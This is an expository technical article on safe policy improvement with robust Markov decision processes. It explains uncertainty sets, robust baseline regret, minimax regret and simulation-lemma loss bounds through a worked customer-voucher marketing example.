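# Safe policy improvement with robust Markov decision processes: limiting losses against a baseline when the transition model is uncertain

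## What is safe policy improvement, and what is a robust MDP?

Safe policy improvement is the problem of using only recorded data to replace a decision rule already in use with a better one, with a guarantee that the new rule will do no worse than the old. It belongs to reinforcement learning and operations research, two fields that study sequences of decisions in which each choice affects both the immediate payoff and the situation in which the next choice is made. One family of solutions uses a robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, which puts error margins around a model of the environment and rates each decision rule by how it would do in the worst environment inside those margins.

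Suppose a company has a simple marketing rule of leaving customers alone when they stop buying. It has a log of what its customers did each month under this rule, plus ten records from a small trial in which it mailed vouchers to lapsed customers. An analyst studies the log and proposes sending vouchers to every lapsed customer. The marketing manager would like the extra profit, but a model's prediction is a weak reason to drop a rule that works. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes the same problem in hospitals and investment firms, where the manager will not allow an untested strategy without some assurance, for instance that it performs at least as well as the existing one. The analyst has to provide that assurance before the company tries the new rule on customers.

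The central proposal, from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016), is to choose the rule whose advantage over the current one is largest in the worst environment that the data allow.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states x, a set of actions a, a reward r(x, a) for taking action a in state x, transition probabilities P(x′ | x, a) of moving to state x′, a distribution p₀ over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. R_max is the largest absolute reward.

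A policy π is the decision rule. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state; a randomised policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. The policy now in use is the baseline policy, π_B. The discounted return of a policy π under transition probabilities ξ is the expected sum of its rewards, each shrunk by the discount:

ρ(π, ξ) = E[ r(X₀, A₀) + γ r(X₁, A₁) + γ² r(X₂, A₂) + … ]

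Here X₀ is drawn from p₀ and the policy supplies the actions. The value function v(x) is the same sum when the process starts in state x.

In the company's case there are two states, active and lapsed. An active customer brings in 10 a month and stays active with probability 0.9. A lapsed customer brings in nothing and, if left alone, comes back with probability 0.15. Let γ be 0.8, low for monthly decisions but convenient for arithmetic. The values under the baseline then satisfy two equations:

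v(active) = 10 + 0.8 × [0.9 v(active) + 0.1 v(lapsed)]

v(lapsed) = 0 + 0.8 × [0.15 v(active) + 0.85 v(lapsed)]

The solution is v(active) = 40 and v(lapsed) = 15. If every customer starts active, the baseline's return is 40, compared with a maximum of R_max/(1 − γ) = 50 for a customer who never lapses.

The occupancy of a state is the discounted share of time that a policy spends there. It equals (1 − γ) times the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ times the probability of being in that state at step t. Under the baseline, occupancy is 0.8 for active and 0.2 for lapsed. Multiplying each state's occupancy by its reward, summing, and dividing by 1 − γ gives the return, 0.8 × 10 / 0.2 = 40. The harm from a modelling error in a state is proportional to that state's occupancy.

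### The nominal model and why it flatters new policies

The analyst does not know the true transition probabilities, P*. The log yields an estimate P̂. For each state and action, the analyst counts how often each next state followed and divides by the number of times that the pair occurred:

P̂(x′ | x, a) = N(x, a, x′) / N(x, a)

As Iyengar (2002) notes in *Robust dynamic programming*, these frequencies are the maximum-likelihood estimate, the probabilities that make the recorded data most likely. The nominal model is the MDP that uses P̂ in place of P*. Petrik and colleagues assume that the rewards are known exactly, so the model's only errors are in its transition probabilities.

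The company has thousands of records of the baseline's actions, so its estimates of 0.9 and 0.15 are close to the true probabilities. It has only ten records of vouchers, which cost 2 each. Four of the ten customers who got one came back within the month, so the nominal model uses a return rate of 0.4. Solving the two equations again with these numbers gives v(active) = 42, an apparent improvement of 2 over the baseline. But if vouchers have no effect and the true rate is still 0.15, the company pays for them anyway and v(active) drops to 38. Vouchers improve on the baseline only if the true return rate is above 0.25.

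A sample of ten can easily be unlucky, and optimisation makes the problem worse because it searches among many noisy estimates and keeps the highest. If the company had tried ten useless voucher designs on ten customers each, each design would have about a 5% chance of four or more returns. The chance that at least one design did this well would be about 40%, and the optimiser would pick that design. The largest estimate is too high on average, even if each estimate is right on average. In an MDP the error also spreads, since an inflated value for one state raises the computed value of every state that leads to it. The baseline's estimate doesn't have this bias, because the company did not pick the baseline for its score in this log, and the log has far more data about it.

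How much this matters depends on the problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) observe in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities. Petrik and colleagues tested this on a synthetic problem loosely modelled on customers using a website. The states form a grid whose columns represent the stage of the interaction and whose rows represent the customer's condition, such as overall satisfaction. The baseline was the best policy for someone who ignores the rows. They gathered samples with a uniformly random policy, built and solved the nominal model, and averaged the results over 40 runs. With few samples, the nominal policy could do significantly worse than the baseline, even though the baseline ignored the customer's condition. Because this is a single artificial domain, the result shows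 that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

### Error margins and the uncertainty set

The remedy starts with an honest statement of how wrong P̂ may be. The error function e(x, a) is an upper bound on the L1 distance between the estimated and the true next-state probabilities, that is, on the sum of the absolute differences:

‖P*(·|x, a) − P̂(·|x, a)‖₁ ≤ e(x, a)

The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so e = 2 means that nothing is known about a pair's transition probabilities, and e = 0 means that they are known exactly. The bound can come from domain knowledge or from sample counts, though a bound from sample counts holds only with a stated probability. For the vouchers, e = 0.5 is reasonable because it allows a return rate as low as 0.15, which is about the lowest rate at which four returns out of ten would not be very surprising.

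All the transition models that respect these margins together make up the uncertainty set:

Ξ = { ξ : ‖ξ(·|x, a) − P̂(·|x, a)‖₁ ≤ e(x, a) for all x, a }

If the error function is correct, Ξ contains P*. We don't know which member of Ξ is P*, but anything that holds for every member also holds for P*. All the guarantees in this field depend on this inference.

### The robust MDP

A robust MDP is an MDP in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from Ξ, after the policy is fixed, to minimize the return. The adversary is a device for calculating the worst case and doesn't represent a real opponent. The solution is the policy with the highest worst-case return, max over π of min over ξ ∈ Ξ of ρ(π, ξ).

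The standard way to solve an ordinary MDP is to start from any guess at the value function and apply the Bellman update over and over: replace each state's value by the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted expected next value. The robust Bellman update inserts a minimum:

v(x) ← max over a of { r(x, a) + γ · min over p of Σ p(x′) v(x′) }

where p ranges over the distributions within L1 distance e(x, a) of P̂(·|x, a), and the sum runs over next states x′. Iyengar proved that this update is a contraction: applied to two different guesses, it shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single value function from any starting point. With γ = 0.8, twenty rounds reduce the initial error to about 1% of its size.

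For L1 margins, a short procedure computes the inner minimum. It ranks the next states by value, then moves probability from the best to the worst, up to a total of e/2. If the best state runs out of probability, the procedure continues with the second best. The limit is e/2 because moved probability counts twice in the L1 distance, once at the state it leaves and once at the state it reaches.

Suppose an action leads to one of three next states, with e = 0.6, so that the adversary can move 0.3:

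| Next state | Value | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 40 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Lapsed | 15 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Unsubscribed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first 0.2 comes from "active", which is then empty, and the other 0.1 comes from "lapsed". The expected next value falls from 15.5 to 6. Apart from the ranking there is almost nothing to compute, and Iyengar puts the cost at the order of n log n operations for n next states, which is the cost of sorting them. (The technical-report version of the paper has the correct half in its main formula but drops it in the line that gives the cut-off value, so code copied from that line will go wrong.)

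In the voucher problem, one update reverses the decision. With values of 40 for "active" and 15 for "lapsed", leaving a lapsed customer alone is worth 15. In the nominal model, sending a voucher is worth −2 + 0.8 × (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 15) = 18, so the nominal policy is to send it. The adversary can move 0.25 of probability from "active" to "lapsed", which cuts the return rate to 0.15 and the value of sending a voucher to 13. This is less than 15, so the robust policy is to leave the customer alone.

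A robust policy can lose return when the nominal model is right. Iyengar gave an early estimate of this loss on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the only decision is when to quit. The margins were based on relative entropy, another measure of distance between distributions. At a confidence level of 95%, the loss was about 15% of the achievable return, but the robust policy's worst-case return was more than two and a half times that of the nominal policy. The second comparison favours the robust policy because worst-case return is what it maximises, and Iyengar calls the experiments preliminary. The suggested explanation for the results is perhaps more informative than the figures. The two policies may differ in only a few critical states.

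### Rectangular sets, and why they make the problem solvable

The robust update treats each state-action pair separately, which is valid only if the adversary can choose separately for each pair. An uncertainty set with this property is called rectangular. The set Ξ above is (x, a)-rectangular because it has one margin for each state-action pair, and distorting one pair doesn't limit how much the adversary can distort the others.

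A looser version is s-rectangular, where s stands for state. Russel (2019), in *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a budget that all the actions in a state share. In the notation used here:

Σ over a of ‖ξ(·|x, a) − P̂(·|x, a)‖₁ ≤ ψ(x)

Say the company can mail a lapsed customer or phone. If it always mails, the adversary uses its whole budget on mail. If it tosses a coin, any probability the adversary shifts under one action affects only half of the customers. The best policy against s-rectangular sets may therefore have to randomise. Iyengar showed that a deterministic policy is always good enough against (x, a)-rectangular sets, because the adversary has a full margin for every action.

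With either kind of rectangularity, the worst case over the whole environment splits into smaller worst cases, one for each state-action pair or each state, that the update can handle one at a time. As Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann note, some stationary policy (one that does not change over time) then attains the best worst-case return, the optimal values satisfy a robust Bellman equation, and robust versions of the classical algorithms find an optimal policy in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Without rectangularity, more distortion in one state can reduce the distortion allowed in another, and no state-by-state update can account for this. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), as summarised by Russel, gave polynomial-time algorithms for both rectangular kinds and showed that the general case has none unless P = NP, which most computer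 scientists believe to be false.

In practice, robustness adds a moderate amount of computing time. In their conference paper *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that, for margins based on likelihood or relative entropy, it multiplies computing time by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the required accuracy. Iyengar timed value iteration on random problems with ten actions per state, using a quadratic approximation to relative entropy. The robust version took about twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

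Rectangularity is often a false assumption, and it errs on the side of caution. If a recession would depress the response to vouchers in every region at once, a bad result in one region would not occur alongside a good one in the next, and good data from one region would narrow the margin for all the others. A rectangular set ignores such links, so it includes environments in which every estimate is wrong in the worst way at the same time.

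Taken literally, rectangularity also lets the adversary pick new probabilities every time the process returns to the same state, even though the company's true return rate is presumably one fixed number. This is harmless for stationary policies. Iyengar proved that such a policy has the same worst-case return whether the adversary must commit to one choice or may keep changing it, because the adversary's best response to a fixed policy is itself fixed.

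### What "safe" means

Petrik and colleagues call a policy π safe if its true return is guaranteed to be no lower than the baseline's:

ρ(π, P*) ≥ ρ(π_B, P*)

Both sides use the true transitions P*. When the error function comes from data, the guarantee holds with the probability stated for the error bounds. The baseline is always safe, so the difficulty is finding a safe policy that improves on it.

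This definition of safety is narrower than the everyday one. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, safety often means avoiding dangerous states regardless of the reward, as when a robot must not fall down the stairs. The definition here compares two expected returns, averaged over starting states and chance, and forbids no states. A safe policy can therefore treat some customers worse than the baseline did, and it can have a bad year. In a hospital, a safe policy could send more patients into a critical condition than the old one did, provided that the reward function counts the gains elsewhere as larger. If the baseline is reckless, a safe policy may be just as reckless. The voucher policy endangers nobody, but it is unsafe in this sense if the true return rate is below 0.25.

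Since P* is unknown, the analyst cannot check the definition directly, but she can compare the two policies in every model in Ξ. With e = 0.5, the voucher's return rate may lie between 0.15 and 0.65. The new policy's return is then between 38 and 44, against the baseline's 40, so the ten records do not justify the switch. If a larger trial again found a rate of 0.4 and reduced e to 0.3, the new policy's worst-case return would be exactly 40, which would give the manager her guarantee.

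## Why put the baseline inside the worst case?

The voucher comparison was simple because the baseline's return was the same in every model that the data allow. Often the baseline's return is uncertain too. The log may be short, or some states may be so rare that the company has little experience of even its usual actions there. The analyst must then compare the new policy's worst case with an estimate of the baseline's return, the baseline's best case, or the baseline's return in the same model, and the choice determines whether many good policies are accepted.

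### Testing a finished policy

In the simplest scheme, the analyst computes a promising policy by any method, then tests it and keeps the baseline if the test fails. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a version that needs no model of the environment. The user picks a minimum acceptable return, ρ₋, and an error rate, δ. The algorithm either outputs a policy or reports that it found no solution, and the probability that it outputs a policy whose true return is below ρ₋ is at most δ.

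The algorithm estimates the new policy's return by importance sampling, which reweights records of the old policy. For each step in a customer's recorded history of states, actions and rewards, it divides the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action by the probability that the old policy took it. It then multiplies the history's return by the product of these ratios. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, provided that the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one uses. The log fails this condition because the company's rule never mails anyone. Every history with a lapsed month therefore gets a weight of zero under the voucher policy.

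Even with suitable data, the weights vary widely. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, that history gets a weight of 1,024, while many others get weights near zero. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence bound on the average weighted return. They tried a concentration inequality, which needs no further assumptions about the weighted returns. They also tried two approximations that need less data: Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the average varies.

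They also split the data, using a fifth of the histories to search for a candidate policy and the rest to test that candidate once. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data, each with error rate δ, the chance of passing a bad one could reach 2δ, and a real search considers far more than two. The risk can also grow when a company repeats the whole procedure. The original paper bounded the error over k rounds by 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound for ten rounds is 50%, though the actual risk may be lower.

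The test is cautious in practice. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the algorithm never changed policy with 50 recorded histories when it used the concentration inequality, but it did with 900. With 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. In the repeated version of the procedure, bad policies passed less than 0.6% of the time, although the limit was 5%. No bad policies passed on a small grid problem or on a digital marketing problem built from a large company's data. The algorithm therefore probably turned down some policies it could have adopted.

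For our purposes, the weak point is that the user supplies ρ₋ as a fixed number, which in these experiments was an estimate of the initial policy's return. The guarantee therefore covers errors in the new policy's estimated return but not in the baseline's. If ρ₋ is too low, a policy can pass and still be worse than the baseline.

Petrik and colleagues give a model-based form that closes this gap. They solve the robust MDP to get a candidate π₀ and adopt it only if

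min over ξ ∈ Ξ of ρ(π₀, ξ) > max over ξ ∈ Ξ of ρ(π_B, ξ)

This accept-or-reject test is safe because Ξ contains P*, so the candidate's true return is at least the left side and the baseline's true return is at most the right side. The paper calls this kind of comparison the standard approach and cites Thomas and colleagues, but their original algorithm compares the candidate with a single number. Replacing that number with the baseline's best case makes the guarantee complete but also makes the test much harder to pass.

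### Four methods from 2015

A year earlier, Chow and colleagues had avoided the difficulty by assuming that the baseline's true return, ρ(π_B, P*), is known. They argue that this is reasonable because the company's log is often large enough to estimate the return of the policy that produced it. They offer four ways to find a safe policy, which require increasing computation and are, by their account, decreasingly conservative. The first three have the same proven loss bounds, so the benefit of more computation there is finding a usable policy more often.

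**The reward-adjusted MDP.** The cheapest method leaves the nominal model's transitions alone and charges each action for its uncertainty:

r̂(x, a) = r(x, a) − γ R_max e(x, a) / (1 − γ)

A state's value is at most R_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value, which is 50 for the company. An L1 error of e in the transition probabilities can therefore change the expected next value by at most 50e, or 40e after one step of discounting. The formula deducts this amount, so a policy's return in the adjusted MDP is never higher than its true return. If the adjusted return exceeds the baseline's known return, the policy is safe. The adjusted problem is an ordinary MDP that standard software can solve.

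The penalty is usually far too high, because it is accurate only if a mistaken transition could move the customer between states with the highest and lowest possible values. With e = 0.5, the penalty for sending a voucher is 20, whereas the adversary in the robust MDP lowered the voucher's value by only 5. In the nominal model, sending the voucher is worth 3 more than leaving the customer alone. If we take the baseline's own transitions as known, the voucher policy therefore passes under the reward adjustment only when e is below 0.075, compared with 0.3 under the robust MDP. Error bounds from samples shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the reward adjustment needs about sixteen times as many vouchers in the trial.

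The robust MDP method adopts the robust policy if that policy's worst-case return exceeds the baseline's known return. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case return over the uncertainty set is at least its return in the reward-adjusted MDP, so any policy that passes under the reward adjustment also passes here. They report that the robust MDP takes on the order of |A||X|³ log|X|/(1 − γ) operations for |X| states and |A| actions, against |A||X|²/(1 − γ) for the adjusted MDP, but the sorting procedure for L1 margins removes one factor of |X|. I don't expect the reward adjustment's extra caution to be justified in many cases.

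**The augmented robust MDP.** The robust policy is the best one for a worst case that will probably not happen. A company might prefer the policy that does best in the nominal model, as long as it is safe. Chow and colleagues therefore maximise ρ(π, P̂) subject to a worst-case return no lower than the baseline's. They then replace the constraint by adding the worst-case return, weighted by λ, to the objective, and solve a robust MDP each time they adjust λ.

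The algorithm tracks both returns by following two copies of the process, one in the adversary's model and one in the nominal model. Each state of the augmented problem is a pair of original states, so 1,000 states become a million. The resulting policy chooses actions based on the states of both copies, so the company would have to run the simulator beside the real system for as long as it used the policy.

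Chow and colleagues prove that whenever the robust method finds a safe policy other than the baseline, the augmented method does too. They also say the converse can fail, but this seems possible only in a tie. The robust policy has the highest worst-case return of any policy, so if it falls short of the baseline's return, no other policy satisfies the constraint either. The augmented method's main advantage seems to be a higher nominal return when both methods succeed.

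**Combining the robust and baseline policies.** All three methods so far can reject a candidate policy that beats the baseline in every model of the uncertainty set. When they reject a candidate, they keep the baseline in every state, including those where the data are excellent. Chow and colleagues illustrate this with an MDP made of two separate parts, one with a precise model and one with a poor model. The process is equally likely to start in either part.

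Some numbers make the problem plain. Suppose the company serves North and South, with equally many customers, and the baseline earns 40 in each. In North the model is precise and a new policy earns 42. In South the model is so poor that the baseline itself has a worst-case return of 30. The sensible plan is to use the new policy in North and the old one in South. Its worst-case return is (42 + 30)/2 = 36, which is below 40, so the plan fails. But it is better than the baseline by 1 in every possible model, because in South the two plans are the same. (The known return of 40 would rule out most of the bad models for South, but none of the three methods uses it to narrow the uncertainty set.)

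The remedy is to maximise the smallest difference between the two returns. Chow and colleagues state this objective and point out that its solution is safe without a final test, because the baseline is always among the candidates. They add that the method needs the baseline policy but not its return. They warn that the problem can be hard to solve, and they use a heuristic based on value iteration.

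The experimental comparison used the website problem described earlier. The reward-adjusted MDP gave safe but overly conservative policies. The robust MDP was also safe and much less conservative. The heuristic for the combined method improved significantly on the baseline even with few samples, because it changed the policy where samples were plentiful and kept the baseline elsewhere. The comparison left out the augmented method, the most elaborate of the three tests, so that method has no experimental support.

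### One model for both policies

The 2016 paper makes the difference between the returns its main subject and drops the assumption that the baseline's return is known. Petrik and colleagues look for the largest ζ ≥ 0 for which some policy π satisfies ρ(π, ξ) ≥ ρ(π_B, ξ) + ζ in every model ξ ∈ Ξ. This amounts to solving

π_S ∈ arg max over π of min over ξ ∈ Ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ]

The inner minimum is the guaranteed improvement of π, and its negative is the robust baseline regret in the paper's title.

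The proof that π_S is safe takes two lines:

max over π of min over ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] ≥ min over ξ of [ ρ(π_B, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] = 0

ρ(π_S, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) ≥ min over ξ of [ ρ(π_S, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] ≥ 0

The first line holds because the baseline is a candidate policy, and its improvement over itself is zero. The second holds because P* is in Ξ. If no policy beats the baseline in every model, the baseline is a solution.

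We can also show that this objective is never stricter than the accept-or-reject test. Fix any policy π and any model ξ. The return ρ(π, ξ) is at least the smallest return of π over Ξ, and ρ(π_B, ξ) is at most the largest return of the baseline over Ξ. Subtracting gives

ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ≥ min over ξ′ of ρ(π, ξ′) − max over ξ″ of ρ(π_B, ξ″)

This inequality holds for every ξ, including the one that minimises the left side. It also holds for every π, so it still holds when we maximise both sides over policies. Any policy that passes the test therefore has a positive guaranteed improvement.

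The converse is false because ξ′ and ξ″ can be different models. The test lets the adversary pick one model that is bad for the new policy and another that is good for the baseline, but the company will face only one environment. If the analyst knows the baseline's transitions exactly, this freedom does no harm, because the baseline's return is the same in every model. This is true in the voucher case, where both calculations give 38 − 40 = −2. The two calculations can differ when the baseline's return is uncertain.

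### A two-step example

Petrik and colleagues use a two-state problem to show how wide the gap can be. In the first state, everything is known. The baseline takes an action that earns 0, while a better action earns 1. Both actions lead to the second state, where both policies do the same thing and the outcome is uncertain. It is either a gain or a loss of 10 after discounting.

| Model | Baseline's return | Better policy's return | Difference |
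|---|---|---|---|
| Second step gains | +10 | +11 | +1 |
| Second step loses | −10 | −9 | +1 |

Switching is clearly the better choice in this table, but the accept-or-reject test rejects the better policy because it compares that policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best return, +10. The 2016 objective selects the better policy because its guaranteed improvement over the baseline is +1.

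The baseline fails the same test. Its worst return is −10 and its best is +10, so the company could not justify even its current policy by this standard. Any baseline would fail, because its worst return can never exceed its best. To pass, a new policy has to make up for the whole spread of the baseline's possible returns, even when that spread has little to do with the proposed change. Here the better action would have to earn more than 20, and a larger gamble in the second state would raise that threshold. Petrik and colleagues conclude that using the test can lose an arbitrarily large amount of return compared with using their objective.

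Chow and colleagues had used nearly the same example, but they assumed that the baseline's return is known. The better policy has a worst-case return of −9, so it fails if the second step really gains, because the baseline then returns +10, and passes if the step really loses, because the baseline then returns −10. Oddly, the company would therefore adopt the improvement only in the bad environment, although it is worth exactly as much in the good one.

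The idea resembles a paired comparison in statistics. To find out whether a new tyre wears better than an old one, it makes more sense to fit both to the same car than to compare the worst car on new tyres with the best car on old ones, because whatever affects both tyres equally then cancels out.

How much uncertainty cancels depends on how much the two policies share. Suppose the better action led instead to a different state with its own gamble of ±10. With a rectangular uncertainty set, the adversary could make the new policy lose its gamble and the baseline win, so the guaranteed improvement would be 1 − 20 = −19, the same as the margin by which the policy fails the test. The 2016 objective therefore offers little advantage for a new policy that takes different actions from the baseline throughout.

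Suppose the two policies overlap only partly, because the better action leads to the original gamble half the time and otherwise ends the process. The new policy returns 6 if the gamble wins and −4 if it loses, while the baseline returns +10 or −10. The difference is −4 when the gamble wins and +6 when it loses. The worst model for the comparison is therefore the one in which both policies earn more, because the new policy misses half of the winnings. This is easy to get wrong for someone used to ordinary robust optimisation, where the worst model is the one that minimises the new policy's own return.

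The objective also has a limitation: it measures only improvement over the baseline, so a policy with a guaranteed improvement of +1 may still have a return of −9. A firm that goes bankrupt if its return falls below some fixed level should worry about worst-case return. Guaranteed improvement is the right criterion for a firm that will otherwise keep using the baseline, because that firm will bear the risk shared by both policies either way.

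### Regret against the best policy

The word "regret" was already in use in this field for a different comparison. In Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, it means the gap between the chosen strategy and the best strategy for the parameters that turn out to be true:

regret(π, ξ) = max over π′ of ρ(π′, ξ) − ρ(π, ξ)

The minimax regret policy makes the largest such gap, over all ξ ∈ Ξ, as small as possible. The comparison policy now changes from model to model, while Petrik and colleagues compare with the same baseline throughout. (Online reinforcement learning has yet another meaning of regret, the total reward lost while an algorithm is still learning.)

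Minimax regret is meant to address a problem with optimising worst-case return. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) explain in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that a policy designed for the worst model may do poorly in most of the others. If every policy does badly in a model, choosing the wrong one loses little, so minimax regret gives that model little weight and concentrates on models in which the choice matters.

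It does not protect the baseline, however. Take the ten voucher records again, with a return of 38 to 44 for vouchers and 40 for leaving customers alone. If the company has to choose one or the other, the three criteria give:

| Criterion | Send vouchers | Leave alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 38 | 40 | Leave alone |
| Guaranteed improvement over the baseline | −2 | 0 | Leave alone |
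| Largest regret against the best policy | 2 | 4 | Send vouchers |

Under minimax regret, the company should mail the vouchers, risking a loss of 2 to avoid missing a gain of 4. This is sensible for someone with no prior commitment to either policy, but it does not give the marketing manager the requested assurance that profits would not fall. Regret against the best policy treats a missed gain as being as bad as an equal loss, while regret against the baseline counts only the loss and keeps the company on its baseline policy if no improvement is certain.

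The two kinds of regret also lead to different research problems. Xu and Mannor found that minimax regret is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain, so probably no algorithm can solve every large instance in reasonable time. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) extended the criterion to uncertain transitions. Its method draws a finite sample of complete models and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the sample. Because each sampled model covers every state, the method can represent links between errors in different states, which a rectangular set cannot.

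Rigter and colleagues' exact formulation becomes slow as the sample grows, so they also propose a short-sighted substitute, cumulative expected regret. It adds up, over time, the gap between the highest immediate reward available in each state and the reward of the action taken. This would be a poor guide in the company's problem, because leaving a lapsed customer alone earns 0 immediately and a voucher costs 2. The substitute therefore assigns no regret to leaving customers alone in any model, including the one where vouchers are worth 4 more. In their experiments, policies chosen this way often did poorly on true minimax regret.

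Their own method measures the long-run value that each action gives up relative to the best policy, and sums these losses with a Bellman equation. They present it as exact when the uncertainties are independent across state-action pairs. For linked uncertainties, they let the adversary change models only once every n steps, so a larger n gives a better approximation but takes more computation. They have medical decisions in mind, where regulators must examine a fixed policy before anyone uses it. A hospital choosing its first treatment protocol might well want the smallest possible regret against the best policy, while one that already has a working protocol would first want to know whether the replacement could do worse.

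## How much can the chosen policy still lose?

A safe policy does at least as well as the baseline, but it can fall well short of the best policy. In the voucher problem, for instance, keeping the baseline loses 4 relative to the best policy if vouchers work as well as the ten records allow.

Loss against the baseline, ρ(π_B, P*) − ρ(π_S, P*), is at most zero whenever P* lies in Ξ, as the two-line safety proof showed. Loss against the best policy needs more work. Write π* for the policy with the highest return in the true model, and let

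Φ(π) = ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π, P*)

The loss Φ is never negative, and no general method makes it zero when the model is imprecise. The 2015 and 2016 theorems bound it in terms of the error function.

### From wrong probabilities to wrong returns

All of these bounds depend on one lemma, which limits how much a policy's return can change when the transition probabilities change. Researchers usually call it the simulation lemma. Fix a policy and two models with the same rewards r. Let P₁ and P₂ be the policy's state-to-state transition matrices in the two models, and v₁ and v₂ its value functions. Each value function satisfies v = r + γPv. Subtracting one equation from the other, then adding and subtracting γP₁v₂, gives

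v₁ − v₂ = γP₁(v₁ − v₂) + γ(P₁ − P₂)v₂

Moving the first term on the right to the left side and inverting the matrix gives

v₁ − v₂ = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ γ(P₁ − P₂)v₂

So far this is exact. For each state, (P₁ − P₂)v₂ is the error in the expected next value caused by using the wrong probabilities. The inverse matrix equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so it adds up these errors over all future visits, discounting later ones.

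The voucher policy illustrates the identity. Suppose the true return rate is 0.15 and the nominal rate is 0.4. In the nominal model, an active customer is worth 42 and a lapsed one 22, so overstating the return rate by 0.25 inflates the expected next value by 0.25 × 20 = 5, or 4 after discounting. The policy's occupancy of the lapsed state is 0.2, or 0.2/(1 − γ) = 1 discounted visit. The total error is therefore 4, which equals the gap between the predicted return of 42 and the true return of 38.

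To get a bound without knowing v₂, Petrik and colleagues use Hölder's inequality: a weighted sum is at most the total absolute weight times the largest absolute value in the sum. Here the weights are the differences in probability, which total at most e, and no state's value exceeds R_max/(1 − γ). Therefore

|ρ(π, P₁) − ρ(π, P₂)| ≤ γR_max/(1 − γ)² × Σ u₁(x) e_π(x)

where u₁(x) is the policy's occupancy of state x in the first model and e_π(x) is the error bound for the action it takes there. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the largest possible value and the other from converting occupancy into visits. For the voucher policy, with e = 0.5, the bound is 200 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20, five times the true change. As with the reward adjustment, part of the excess arises because the bound allows for states worth +50 and −50.

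*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the loss bound for transition errors grows with the square of the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and that reward errors are much less serious because their bound grows only linearly with the horizon. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, an error of 0.01 in every reward changes the return by at most 0.1, while an L1 error of 0.01 in every transition distribution can change it by up to 0.9. This makes it more reasonable to assume that the rewards are known exactly.

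The lemma applies unchanged when one of the two models is the nominal model P̂. Two other members of Ξ can lie on opposite sides of P̂, each a distance e away, so they can be up to 2e apart. Comparing P* with an arbitrary ξ ∈ Ξ therefore doubles the bound.

### The nominal policy

Let π_nom be the best policy in the nominal model. Its loss splits into three parts:

Φ(π_nom) = [ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π*, P̂)] + [ρ(π*, P̂) − ρ(π_nom, P̂)] + [ρ(π_nom, P̂) − ρ(π_nom, P*)]

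The middle part is at most zero because π_nom is optimal in P̂. The other two each compare one policy's returns in the true and nominal models, so the lemma covers them. Replacing both weighted errors by the largest error anywhere gives the theorem, which appears in both the 2015 and the 2016 paper:

Φ(π_nom) ≤ 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² × max e(x, a)

With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the factor in front is 180, so an error of 0.1 in every state and action gives a bound of 18. This adds almost no information, because returns in this problem lie between −10 and 10 and no policy can lose more than 20. In general, the bound is tighter than this trivial limit only if the largest error is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99.

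Errors that small take a lot of data. For N(x, a) records of a state-action pair, |X| states and |A| actions, Petrik and colleagues derive the error function

e(x, a) = √( (2/N(x, a)) × ln( |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) )

which holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Their website problem has 36 states and four actions. At 95% confidence, an error of 0.1 would require about 6,600 records of each of the 144 pairs, or nearly a million in total. Their experiment went up to 3,000. Spread evenly, 3,000 records give an error of about 1.8 by this formula, when 2 means total ignorance. A loss bound computed this way would be worthless at every sample size in that experiment, so the evidence there is in the measured returns.

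Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, turn the theorem round to ask how many records would limit the loss to a chosen amount ζ. With V_max as the largest possible return, their condition is that every pair must have at least

8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2|X| |A| 2^|X| / δ )

records. One of their test problems is a grid with 25 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95. If rewards can be as large as 1, V_max is 20, and limiting the loss to 1 at 95% confidence takes about 33 million records of every pair. They report that the largest error in all their experiments would be 2, which makes the theorem trivial. (Their own method copies the baseline's action probabilities for pairs with too few records, so that its guarantee doesn't need this many records of every pair.)

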